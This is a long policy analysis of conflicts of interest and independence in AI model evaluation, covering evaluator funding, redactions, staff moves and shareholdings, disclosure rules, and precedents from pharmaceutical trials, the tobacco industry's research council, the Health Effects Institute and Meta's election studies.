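Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator on the day of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. The firm's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither existed yet.

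The consulting firm Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This gives Accenture some bargaining power, because Anthropic would be reluctant to upset such an important customer. But both companies benefit if businesses trust Claude. The arrangement appears to fail the forum's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, even if Faculty's staff do excellent work.

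METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Its money comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and AISI, and from a small contract to assist the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about seven times CAISI's annual budget. METR could therefore still pay its staff if its relationship with Anthropic broke down.

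AI companies give METR access and a significant number of free tokens, the units of text that models process and customers normally pay for. Donations have made METR's income less dependent on these companies than its access is. METR has evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the company's research.

A pooled fund could help evaluators that have fewer donors than METR. But if companies still decided who got access, they could block the fund's choice by refusing an evaluator they disliked.

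### Secrecy and the reader's need to check

McCandlish's safety argument deserves serious consideration. If METR had described exactly how Anthropic doubled its rate of progress, less careful developers could have copied its methods. Without a right to redact such details, Anthropic would probably have shown METR less, and METR might not have learned enough to reach its conclusion about acceleration.

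However, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed supported several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Members of METR's team disagreed about it. Other experts who saw it might have found a mistake or a better explanation. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and its reports from May and August show that concern for relations with companies can influence that judgement.

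A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence in confidence and publish only whether it agreed with the first. This would fit the forum's proposal to embed several organisations and let them report their disagreements. Both teams would then have to miss a mistake for it to go unnoticed. However, the second team would need funding and access that didn't depend on agreeing with METR or the company.

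Some redactions could also expire. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months on AISI's cyber tests, so many technical advantages probably don't last long. A company might publish withheld research data after a year unless it could give a new reason for secrecy. Details of an unfixed security flaw would have to stay private longer. If exact figures would help a competitor, the company could sometimes release a range instead.

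Evaluators and companies would still disagree about particular redactions. METR has the right to object in public, which can embarrass Anthropic, but readers can't easily judge who is right without seeing the deleted passage. An outside arbiter with access to the full text could settle these disputes if both sides agreed in the contract to accept the ruling. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of its redactions and planned to publish its own analysis of how fast its research was progressing.

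## Staff moves, shareholdings and disclosure

Readers who can't see the evidence behind a safety report have to trust the people who saw it. Some of those people used to work for the company under study, own shares in it or hope to work there. These ties can affect a researcher's judgement long before there is anything to publish, and good publication terms don't remove them.

Many of these ties are also useful. Someone who has trained models at OpenAI probably knows where its safeguards tend to be weak and which reassuring test results mean little. A government can't easily get that knowledge from people who have never worked at an AI company.

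### Moves in both directions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hired several of its leaders from the companies it tests. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025) reports that Jade Leung joined OpenAI in 2021, became governance lead and moved to AISI in October 2023. Some leaders had other backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, whom AISI listed as interim director in June 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

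CAISI's early leadership was a similar mix. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the April 2024 appointments, which included Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and academics from Stanford and the University of Southern California. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it.

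| Person | Before | Institute post | Later or additional post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Governance lead at OpenAI | Chief technology officer, AISI | Prime minister's AI adviser |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Chief scientist, AISI | Co-founder of Resolution, a nonprofit |
| Matt Clifford | Venture capital investor | Vice-chair of AISI's advisory board | Managing director at Anthropic, September 2026 |
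| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | First director of CAISI | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then a research nonprofit | Head of AI safety, CAISI | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |

A former tester who joins a company can help it fix its weaknesses faster, but also knows how the institute designs its tests and could help the company train a model to pass them. Confidentiality rules can stop the tester from handing over the questions, but the tester will still know how the tests work.

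The effect of future job prospects on current staff is harder to predict. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be agreeable, but finding a flaw that Anthropic's own staff missed would also make them a stronger candidate. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively before leaving, with some signs of the opposite among those based in Washington. Lawsuits are public, so future employers could see how tough a lawyer had been. But much of what an AI evaluator finds stays confidential, and often the company being tested is the only potential employer that learns of it.

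None of the careers in the table is evidence that anyone favoured a past or future employer. An institute that refused to hire from companies would avoid suspicion of favouritism but lose much of its expertise. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, reportedly over his time at Anthropic, suggests that officials can also lose their jobs because of the experience those jobs require.

### Dual posts, job hopes and leftover shares

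A professor who also works at a company can bring outside criticism to the company and practical knowledge back to the university. The risk is that the professor may advise the university on the company's products or judge research about them.

In October 2026 Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the company's directors. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that he was stepping down as senior adviser on generative AI to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences. As adviser, he had helped the faculty get access to leading models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

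Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in the company, as CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports, so Stubbs won't gain if its share price rises. But he now has a duty to Anthropic's mission and also sits on a committee that may have to compare Claude with its rivals. He could leave the room for any such discussion.

Students' hopes of a company job are harder to deal with, because a student has no contract with the company and nothing to declare. These hopes can also improve the research, because students who want such jobs have a reason to learn how the most advanced systems work. A university can reduce the pressure on students by introducing them to several possible employers, including public ones.

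People who leave AI companies often keep shares or options, and this can give the company power over what they say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and it released most former employees from the promise. A former employee who becomes an evaluator may also be unable to sell their shares, because private companies usually restrict who can buy them and when.

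Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026. Once any initial restrictions on selling end, former staff should be able to sell their shares easily, and an institute could reasonably expect them to do so.

### What British and American rules require

British civil servants must tell their department about shares and other business interests that their official position would let them benefit, and follow its instructions on whether to keep or sell them. The Business Appointment Rules apply after they leave, usually for two years for senior staff and one for junior staff. A department can make someone wait before starting a job, limit the work, or ban the person from lobbying the government. The rules are part of civil servants' conditions of employment and no statute backs them, so the government has little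 power over former staff who ignore them.

Former ministers face similar restrictions. Rishi Sunak, prime minister when the UK founded AISI, later became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the committee reviewing such appointments at the time warned that his role could offer "unfair access and influence". The committee barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic. Sunak said his work would be internal and that he would give his earnings to charity.

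American law is stricter about shares. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The ban also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an organisation on whose board the official sits, and a company with which the official is negotiating a job. A government adviser on the OpenAI Foundation's board would therefore have to treat the foundation's stake in OpenAI as a personal one. The foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment includes a commitment that he will recuse himself in his work as a senior technical adviser.

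Small holdings are exempt, generally up to $15,000 in the companies involved, but only if the shares are publicly traded. Before Anthropic listed, a CAISI scientist with $10,000 of its shares would have needed a waiver to test its models. The same holding may now be exempt, although the scientist's incentives are much the same.

A separate federal rule on impartiality normally bars new officials from working on matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it. The rule would have had little effect on Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and joined CAISI three years later. After leaving government, officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally, such as a contract. They can still take a job at that company and advise it privately, as long as they don't share the government's confidential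 information.

Some organisations add their own rules. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of it, and refuses work for which payment depends on the result. Its largest conflict of interest remains because, unlike METR, it charges the companies for its work.

AISI's best-documented rules are agreements with individuals. Ian Hogarth was a technology investor when he became its first chair in June 2023, and four of his investments fell within the institute's scope. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, according to DSIT's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He kept a stake in Stability AI under arrangements that prevent him from gaining personally, but the register doesn't describe those arrangements. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the AI firm was outside the institute's scope. Faculty now tests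 Anthropic's models for Accenture.

Hogarth agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. The published terms include no similar commitment for model assessments. This omission matters less for companies whose shares he sold, but he remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He promised to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, and not to pass on confidential information.

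### An official with unsold shares

Suppose a senior AISI scientist still owns shares in the AI company where she used to work. The shares were worth £200,000 when she joined the institute and are worth £1 million when the company submits its next model for testing. If she finds a fault that delays the launch and the share price falls by 5 per cent, she loses £50,000.

Selling the shares would remove that incentive, but how much the scientist gave up would depend on the terms. Hogarth sold at prices calculated as of June 2023, so that he gained nothing from events after his appointment. On those terms, the scientist would receive £200,000 and give up £800,000. This would protect the institute from suspicion that she profited from her position, but the people AISI most wants to hire could lose a lot of money by taking the job. The US government lets officials sell at the market price. It can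 also let them postpone tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds.

After selling her shares, the scientist would still have friends among the people who built the model, and she might still want to return to the company. If she also owned shares in a rival, selling could leave her biased against the company, because the rival would benefit from a harsh finding.

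If she recused herself instead, a colleague would lead the assessment. AISI would lose the person who best understands this developer, but only when assessing this developer's models. She would still own the shares, and the colleague might report to her and know about them. She may also have designed the test that everyone uses. Because a delay at one company can help another, AISI's findings on rival models could affect the value of her shares too. A strict recusal could therefore cover most of the work she was hired to do.

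If disclosure were the only safeguard, she would assess the model and the report would mention her shares. Her colleagues might check her reasoning more carefully, and another institute could repeat the work if it had access. She would still stand to lose £50,000, and readers could not tell whether this had affected her conclusion. In the United States she would need a waiver to assess the model lawfully.

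For an official who will regularly judge a company's models, the best option is to sell her shares in it. If the company won't allow a sale, she should stay out of the assessment and out of decisions about test methods that could affect it, and her manager should choose a replacement who doesn't report to her. Disclosure would help outsiders check that this had happened.

### When recusal isn't enough

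A plan based on recusal can fail quickly, as the case of Matt Clifford shows. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk science that backs the Alignment Project. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join Anthropic. In August they decided he could do both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and didn't use ARIA's information to help it, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister (McDonald, 2026).

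Clifford's role at Anthropic, announced on 2 September, covers the company's relations with governments outside North America. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called it a lobbying role and said keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government thought any conflict was too significant to manage through recusal.

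Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA. Stan (2026) noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that Clifford presented this as his own choice, while the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Neither Onwurah nor McDonald accuses him in their letters of doing anything improper.

He stayed on as interim chair until 6 November, under tighter conditions. During that time, ARIA could not form new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures, but he didn't specify in his letter at what point recusal would no longer be enough.

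A reasonable test of recusal is how much of the job the person could still do. A board member with a stake in one small company may need to miss an occasional meeting. The chair of an agency that funds a lot of AI research would have to miss many important ones, and his colleagues would still know where he worked. The ban on partnerships also protected ARIA's independence, but it ruled out an agreement with Anthropic that ARIA might have found useful.

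### Who gets to see a disclosure

Clifford's earlier posts show that disclosing an interest to a department may tell the public very little. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* names about 40 companies in which he held shares directly, but gives no values, so readers can't tell a small stake from a large one. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that other interests, including a role with an AI investment fund, were missing from the public register. DSIT replied that he had declared all relevant interests to the department, which could be true even if the register omitted some. ARIA's policy is to collect details of personal shareholdings but not publish them, according to its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026).

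The registers listed in DSIT's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024) cover board and committee members and people whom ministers appoint directly. Most of the scientists who test models are in neither group. The government can choose to publish more, as it did in August 2026 for a civil servant who had joined Sovereign AI, a government unit. The unit's *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) explained how she had joined and said that she would stay out of decisions involving her own interests.

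Junior staff may reasonably object to full publication, which would put details of their savings online, and a list of who owns what could help a company work out whom to recruit or pressure. AISI could publish totals instead, such as how many people on a testing team used to work for the developer, how many hold its shares and how many recused themselves.

### How common company ties are in published research

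Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, measured company ties in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. They downloaded almost 67,000 papers from the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics and kept 58,687 after removing damaged files, papers with missing affiliations and entries that weren't ordinary papers. They then used a program to search the authors' affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd".

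At least one author had a company affiliation on 16,226 papers, or 27.65 per cent. Company authors alone wrote only 1,574 of these, so most were collaborations of some kind. The yearly share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Company authors were most common at EMNLP, a leading conference, where they appeared on 35 per cent of papers, compared with 18 per cent at workshops.

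The study counts every listed company affiliation as a conflict, even if the company has no commercial interest in the paper's subject. It misses professors who list only a university but own shares in an AI company or receive its grants. It also doesn't test whether company papers reach different conclusions from other papers.

The policy article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that five of the article's seventeen authors had company roles that it didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai, which future AI rules might affect.

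The article originally had no disclaimer. In October 2024 its authors added one saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal, but they didn't name the people or the companies. Casper and colleagues record no other reply.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which goes too far. Some of the five were well known as company founders, and anyone in the field could have found out about the rest. But a legislative aide reading the article might have seen only a list of universities, and naming the companies would have taken one sentence. Casper and colleagues also disagree with the article about regulation, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in it, but that doesn't make their complaint less accurate.

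Rules on disclosing funding and competing interests vary by publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires accepted papers to state both in the acknowledgements. Reviewers don't see this section because they receive an anonymous version of the paper. *Nature* requires authors to declare competing interests and prints the declaration with the article. The ACL had no mandatory statement for authors in early 2025, according to Bosten and Kleinberg, who suggested adding a short statement or checkbox to the submission form. Policy articles and blog posts often face no such rule, although ministers are more likely to read them than conference papers.

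### Why disclosure may not correct bias

Readers have to judge how far to discount a conflicted author's claims, and experiments suggest that people are bad at this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar. Each guesser had an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. The researchers paid some advisers when the guesser was accurate and others when the guess was high, and told some guessers about the conflict of interest.

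Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little, and their guesses were higher than those of guessers who hadn't been told. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

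AI researchers are better placed than the guessers, because they can often check a paper's data or repeat its experiments. But expertise doesn't guarantee that they will use a disclosure. In a trial that John and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2019, a medical journal randomly gave some of its reviewers the authors' conflict statements. The 838 reviewers rated manuscripts almost identically, averaging 2.74 out of 5 with the statements and 2.70 without them.

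Readers can also overreact to funding disclosures. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less even when the methods were rigorous. If readers treated AI safety research the same way, company funding would reduce the credibility of careful studies as well as careless ones, and company-funded researchers would have less reason to be careful.

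Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and they gave better advice. A professor can decline a consulting post and an official can usually sell listed shares, so a public register might change their behaviour even if hardly anyone reads it. It would do less about a past job, which nobody can undo, or a student's hope of a future job.

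## What sponsored research in other industries shows about safeguards

Medicine has dealt with company funding for much longer than AI research has, and it has measured most carefully how that funding affects results. The evidence from tobacco, air pollution and social media is less exact, but it shows how other arrangements held up when researchers might find something a sponsor disliked.

### Drug and medical device trials

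The best-known measurement is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review includes 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

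Company-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies had results favouring a drug, one would expect about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies to do so. The reviewers rated the evidence moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

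The reviewers found no sign of careless methods, which would have been the obvious explanation. Company studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients randomly, following up with them and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

Standard quality checks cover whether a trial answered its question fairly, but not whether the question itself was fair. A company can compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know how it compares with a rival drug, or it can test the rival at too low a dose. Either trial can be impeccably run and still produce a misleading result. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said there was no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases" (Medical Xpress, 2017).

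Part of the gap may come from which drugs get tested rather than from bias. Late trials are expensive, so companies have good reason to run them only on drugs that already look promising, while a public funder may take on more doubtful ones. But this wouldn't explain the review's finding that company-sponsored studies were less likely than others to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results.

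Trials that disclosed industry funding usually did not explain what the sponsor had done. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role, and only one of those said the sponsor had no role in the design or analysis.

Almost all the statin trials measured a surrogate, such as cholesterol levels, instead of heart attacks or deaths. Statins do prevent heart attacks, so the surrogate was reasonable. But in 1989 a publicly funded trial that counted deaths found that two drugs for irregular heartbeats were killing patients. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that companies had funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that such drugs were safe and effective, and that many of those scientists became prominent in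 the field.

AI testers also rely on surrogate measures, such as a model's refusal rate on a fixed list of dangerous questions. A company could fund honest researchers who happen to prefer that measure, and their papers would pass any ordinary quality check.

### What trial registration changed

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish most trials unless researchers registered them publicly before enrolling the first patient. Since 2008, American law has also required the results of many trials to be posted. These rules were meant to stop companies from hiding failures.

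Drug companies hid many unfavorable antidepressant trials. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published papers on antidepressants with the 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies had published 37 of them. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published as successes, and only three were published as failures or doubtful results. When Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants in 2022, they found that journals had reported about half of the unsuccessful trials accurately, up from around a tenth.

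Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a larger change in publicly funded trials. They examined 55 large trials of heart treatments supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things had also changed, including ordinary heart care, which may have made further improvement harder to show. But the drop suggests that researchers without a company sponsor had also been choosing the outcomes that looked best.

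Registration hasn't removed the association between industry funding and favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol (the trial's detailed plan) made no significant difference. Heavily cited trials are more likely than most to have succeeded, so these percentages would be too high for medicine as a whole, but the gap between the two groups is still informative.

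An AI register could work in a similar way, with testers recording each planned evaluation and its measure of success before running it. It would be harder to enforce than a register of drug trials, which take some effort to conceal because they need patients, hospitals and ethics approval. An AI company can run a test privately overnight, change the wording, run it again, and then register only the version it liked.

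Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because companies had to report them to a regulator. Without a similar duty, an AI register would include only the evaluations that companies chose to enter, and outsiders would have no other list to check it against.

### The tobacco industry's research council

American cigarette makers set up a research body in 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was becoming hard to ignore. In a newspaper advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", they promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The body became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

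The council had sensible protections on paper. Its first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had been president of the University of Michigan. Scientists applied for grants, an advisory board of academics judged the applications, and the recipients could publish. By its own count, the council eventually spent $282 million on more than 1,000 scientists, who produced almost 6,000 papers.

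Much of that money went to basic research on how cancer and other diseases develop. The work was respectable, and some of it was very good, but little of it dealt directly with what cigarettes did to smokers. Meanwhile, the companies could tell the public that the question was still open and that they were paying for research to answer it.

Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists the Council for Tobacco Research was funding in 1989 and found that the vast majority believed smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. The grants evidently hadn't swayed their opinions, and a check for biased results would probably have cleared most of them. The council influenced research by choosing which topics to fund.

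The council also gave out money in a second way, which outsiders knew much less about. In 1994 a large set of internal documents from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Bero and colleagues (1995) used the documents to show that industry lawyers had chosen "special projects" without going through the academic board. In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, a senior lawyer at the company, wrote that the council had begun as a public relations effort and that some special projects were meant to find scientists who could testify for the industry.

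According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the tobacco industry also promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the industry could do this without falsifying results.

Results did differ when authors writing about a disputed harm had ties to companies. Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94 per cent concluded that the smoke wasn't harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. Companies may have sought out people who already doubted the harm instead of changing anyone's mind, but a reader of the reviews would have been misled either way.

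The academic board couldn't stop any of this. It could reject a weak application, but it couldn't fund a study that nobody proposed, and the lawyers could bypass it. Lawsuits exposed far more than the board did, because courts could force companies to hand over documents. The states' 1998 settlement with the industry closed the council, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used it as part of a decades-long fraud.

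A company-run AI fund could repeat the structure of the cigarette makers' council without anyone intending fraud. Outsiders would learn more from a list of every award, including those made outside the main competition, than from the names of the reviewers. Applicants could also publish their rejected proposals, which would show what the fund had turned down, but not what researchers never proposed.

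### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), in Boston, has the most carefully designed protections of the four cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry chartered it in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. The two often disagreed about regulation, so they had good reason to want a body both would trust. Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, was its first chair and served until 2001.

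GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reports that 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers were funding the Health Effects Institute alongside the EPA. With that many funders, no single manufacturer could do the institute much damage by leaving. The EPA has also committed money for several years at a time, including $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

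HEI separates the people who choose a study from those who judge it. According to HEI Energy, an affiliate that uses the same model, a research committee writes the call for proposals, selects the studies and oversees them. When a study ends, a review committee evaluates the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute then publishes the report and commentary together, free of charge.

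People who chose a study would like it to have gone well, even when no company money is involved, so separating them from the people who judge it guards against that bias. Publishing every report prevents a sponsor from seeing the results first and then deciding which ones to make public. A critical commentary appears next to the study it criticises, so readers don't have to search for it.

The arrangement faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. The Six Cities study, by researchers at Harvard, had followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 it reported that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26 per cent higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997.

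Harvard wouldn't release the raw data because it had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters in Washington handing out fliers that accused the university of hiding "secret" data. EPA records show that the EPA, Congress and industry all asked HEI to examine the American Cancer Society study. HEI examined both that study and Harvard's.

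The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) confirmed the findings that industry groups had questioned. A team led by Daniel Krewski first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers, then tested whether the findings held under other statistical models. The audit found a programming error that had dropped about 1 per cent of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study, including 14 deaths, but correcting it hardly changed the results.

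HEI therefore published a conclusion likely to cost some of its sponsors money, without anyone needing to make the participants' records public. This is a useful precedent for Apollo Research's idea of an outside reviewer who reads an AI company's private records and publishes only a conclusion.

However, the test was less severe than it looks, because the finding suited the EPA, HEI's government sponsor. The reanalysis shows that HEI could disappoint the carmakers that sponsor it while the EPA was satisfied, but it doesn't show how the institute would fare if both disliked a result.

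Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the institute's funding as typically "balanced" between the EPA and the motor vehicle industry, and names the EPA's research office among the parts of the agency involved. More than 1,500 experts at that office have lost their jobs, moved elsewhere or come under pressure to retire, and only 124 researchers remain, according to CleanTechnica's *How EPA Cuts Will Affect US Lives for Generations to Come* (2026). An internal EPA memo said that one office's future research must "align with agency and administration priorities".

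The accounts in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) show how the balance has moved.

| Income and spending, in millions of dollars | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Industry contributions | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Other income | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total income | 13.0 | 13.3 |
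| Total spending | 15.2 | 15.7 |

The EPA's total contribution rose slightly, to about 56 per cent of income, and industry supplied about 40 per cent. But the agency's grants for air pollution, HEI's original subject, fell by almost half. If all the industry money went to that programme, companies provided about 70 per cent of its joint funding, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. The true share may be lower, because the accounts don't divide industry money by programme, and HEI's supporters also include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute.

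HEI has also been spending its reserves. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million in mid-2025, and donors have restricted the use of most of what remains. It was still operating normally in November 2026, inviting applications for a three-year research award and preparing its next annual conference, according to HEI's *Announcements* (2026).

The shift in funding hasn't obviously changed what HEI publishes. One study it released in 2025 found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably helped reduce harm to newborn babies, while local measures against traffic congestion had done little. The first finding supports rules that HEI's industrial sponsors have to follow. But research takes years, so the study reflects earlier funding and earlier decisions about what to study.

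An AI institute could copy the two committees and the publication rule fairly easily. The Alignment Project already combines government and company money, but it has no comparable guarantee that every result will appear with an independent commentary. Other parts of HEI's design would transfer less well. HEI's researchers can measure a city's air without Ford's permission, but researchers who study an unreleased AI model need its developer's permission. HEI's reanalysis also took about three years, and an AI company would have replaced its model several times in that period. The method therefore suits lasting questions, such as whether a type of safeguard works, better than decisions about an imminent launch.

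### Meta's election studies

Meta's studies of the 2020 US election had stronger protections than most company-funded research. The outside academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance, and had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds. Even so, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the process "independence by permission."

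In a 2023 article in *Science*, Wagner described the studies as rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't recommend the arrangement as a model for later projects. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to explain what information existed and how the company had organised it. This made it difficult for the academics to ask for data they hadn't been told about.

In one of the main experiments, researchers replaced users' usual algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. After three months they found no significant effect on users' political polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in July 2023 that the studies added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms did not, by themselves, cause harmful polarisation.

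The experiment was a weak test of that broader claim. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a person who leaves social media for a few weeks to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. That person still lives among people who use the platform, and effects that built up over years may not disappear in three months.

The larger dispute was about Meta's changes to the ordinary feed during the study. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that these reduced such content during the study period, and that journal editors and reviewers didn't know about them when they assessed the first papers. They liken the measures to filters fitted on factory chimneys only while someone is measuring the pollution. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that changes to the feed had cut users' exposure to misinformation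 by about a quarter.

Researchers assigned users to the two feeds at random, and both groups used Facebook during the same weeks, so the comparison is sound for the feeds as they were at that time, despite the emergency measures. But the results may not apply to Facebook on an ordinary day. If the measures made the algorithmic feed temporarily less harmful, the study would understate the harm the feed usually does.

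Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures secret, which is unfair to Meta because not all of them were. Facebook had said before the election that it was preparing emergency steps, and *The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that the company was giving more weight to reliable news sources. Meta also had an obvious reason to act during a tense election, whatever the effect on a study. This is a fairly good defense against a charge of bad faith, but it doesn't explain why readers of the first papers had to learn about the measures from other sources.

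Advance registration is meant to make departures from a plan visible, and one of the studies disclosed about three dozen. But the researchers could report only changes they knew about and considered part of the study, and another team at Meta could alter the study's conditions without changing the analysis plan.

Meta's newer project with the Center for Open Science uses a stricter format, in which a journal reviews the study plan first and promises to publish the results whatever they are, which protects unwelcome findings from rejection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company that already holds the data could still run the analysis privately before deciding whether to offer the study to academics. There is no evidence that Meta has done so here, but the journal would have no way to know if it had.

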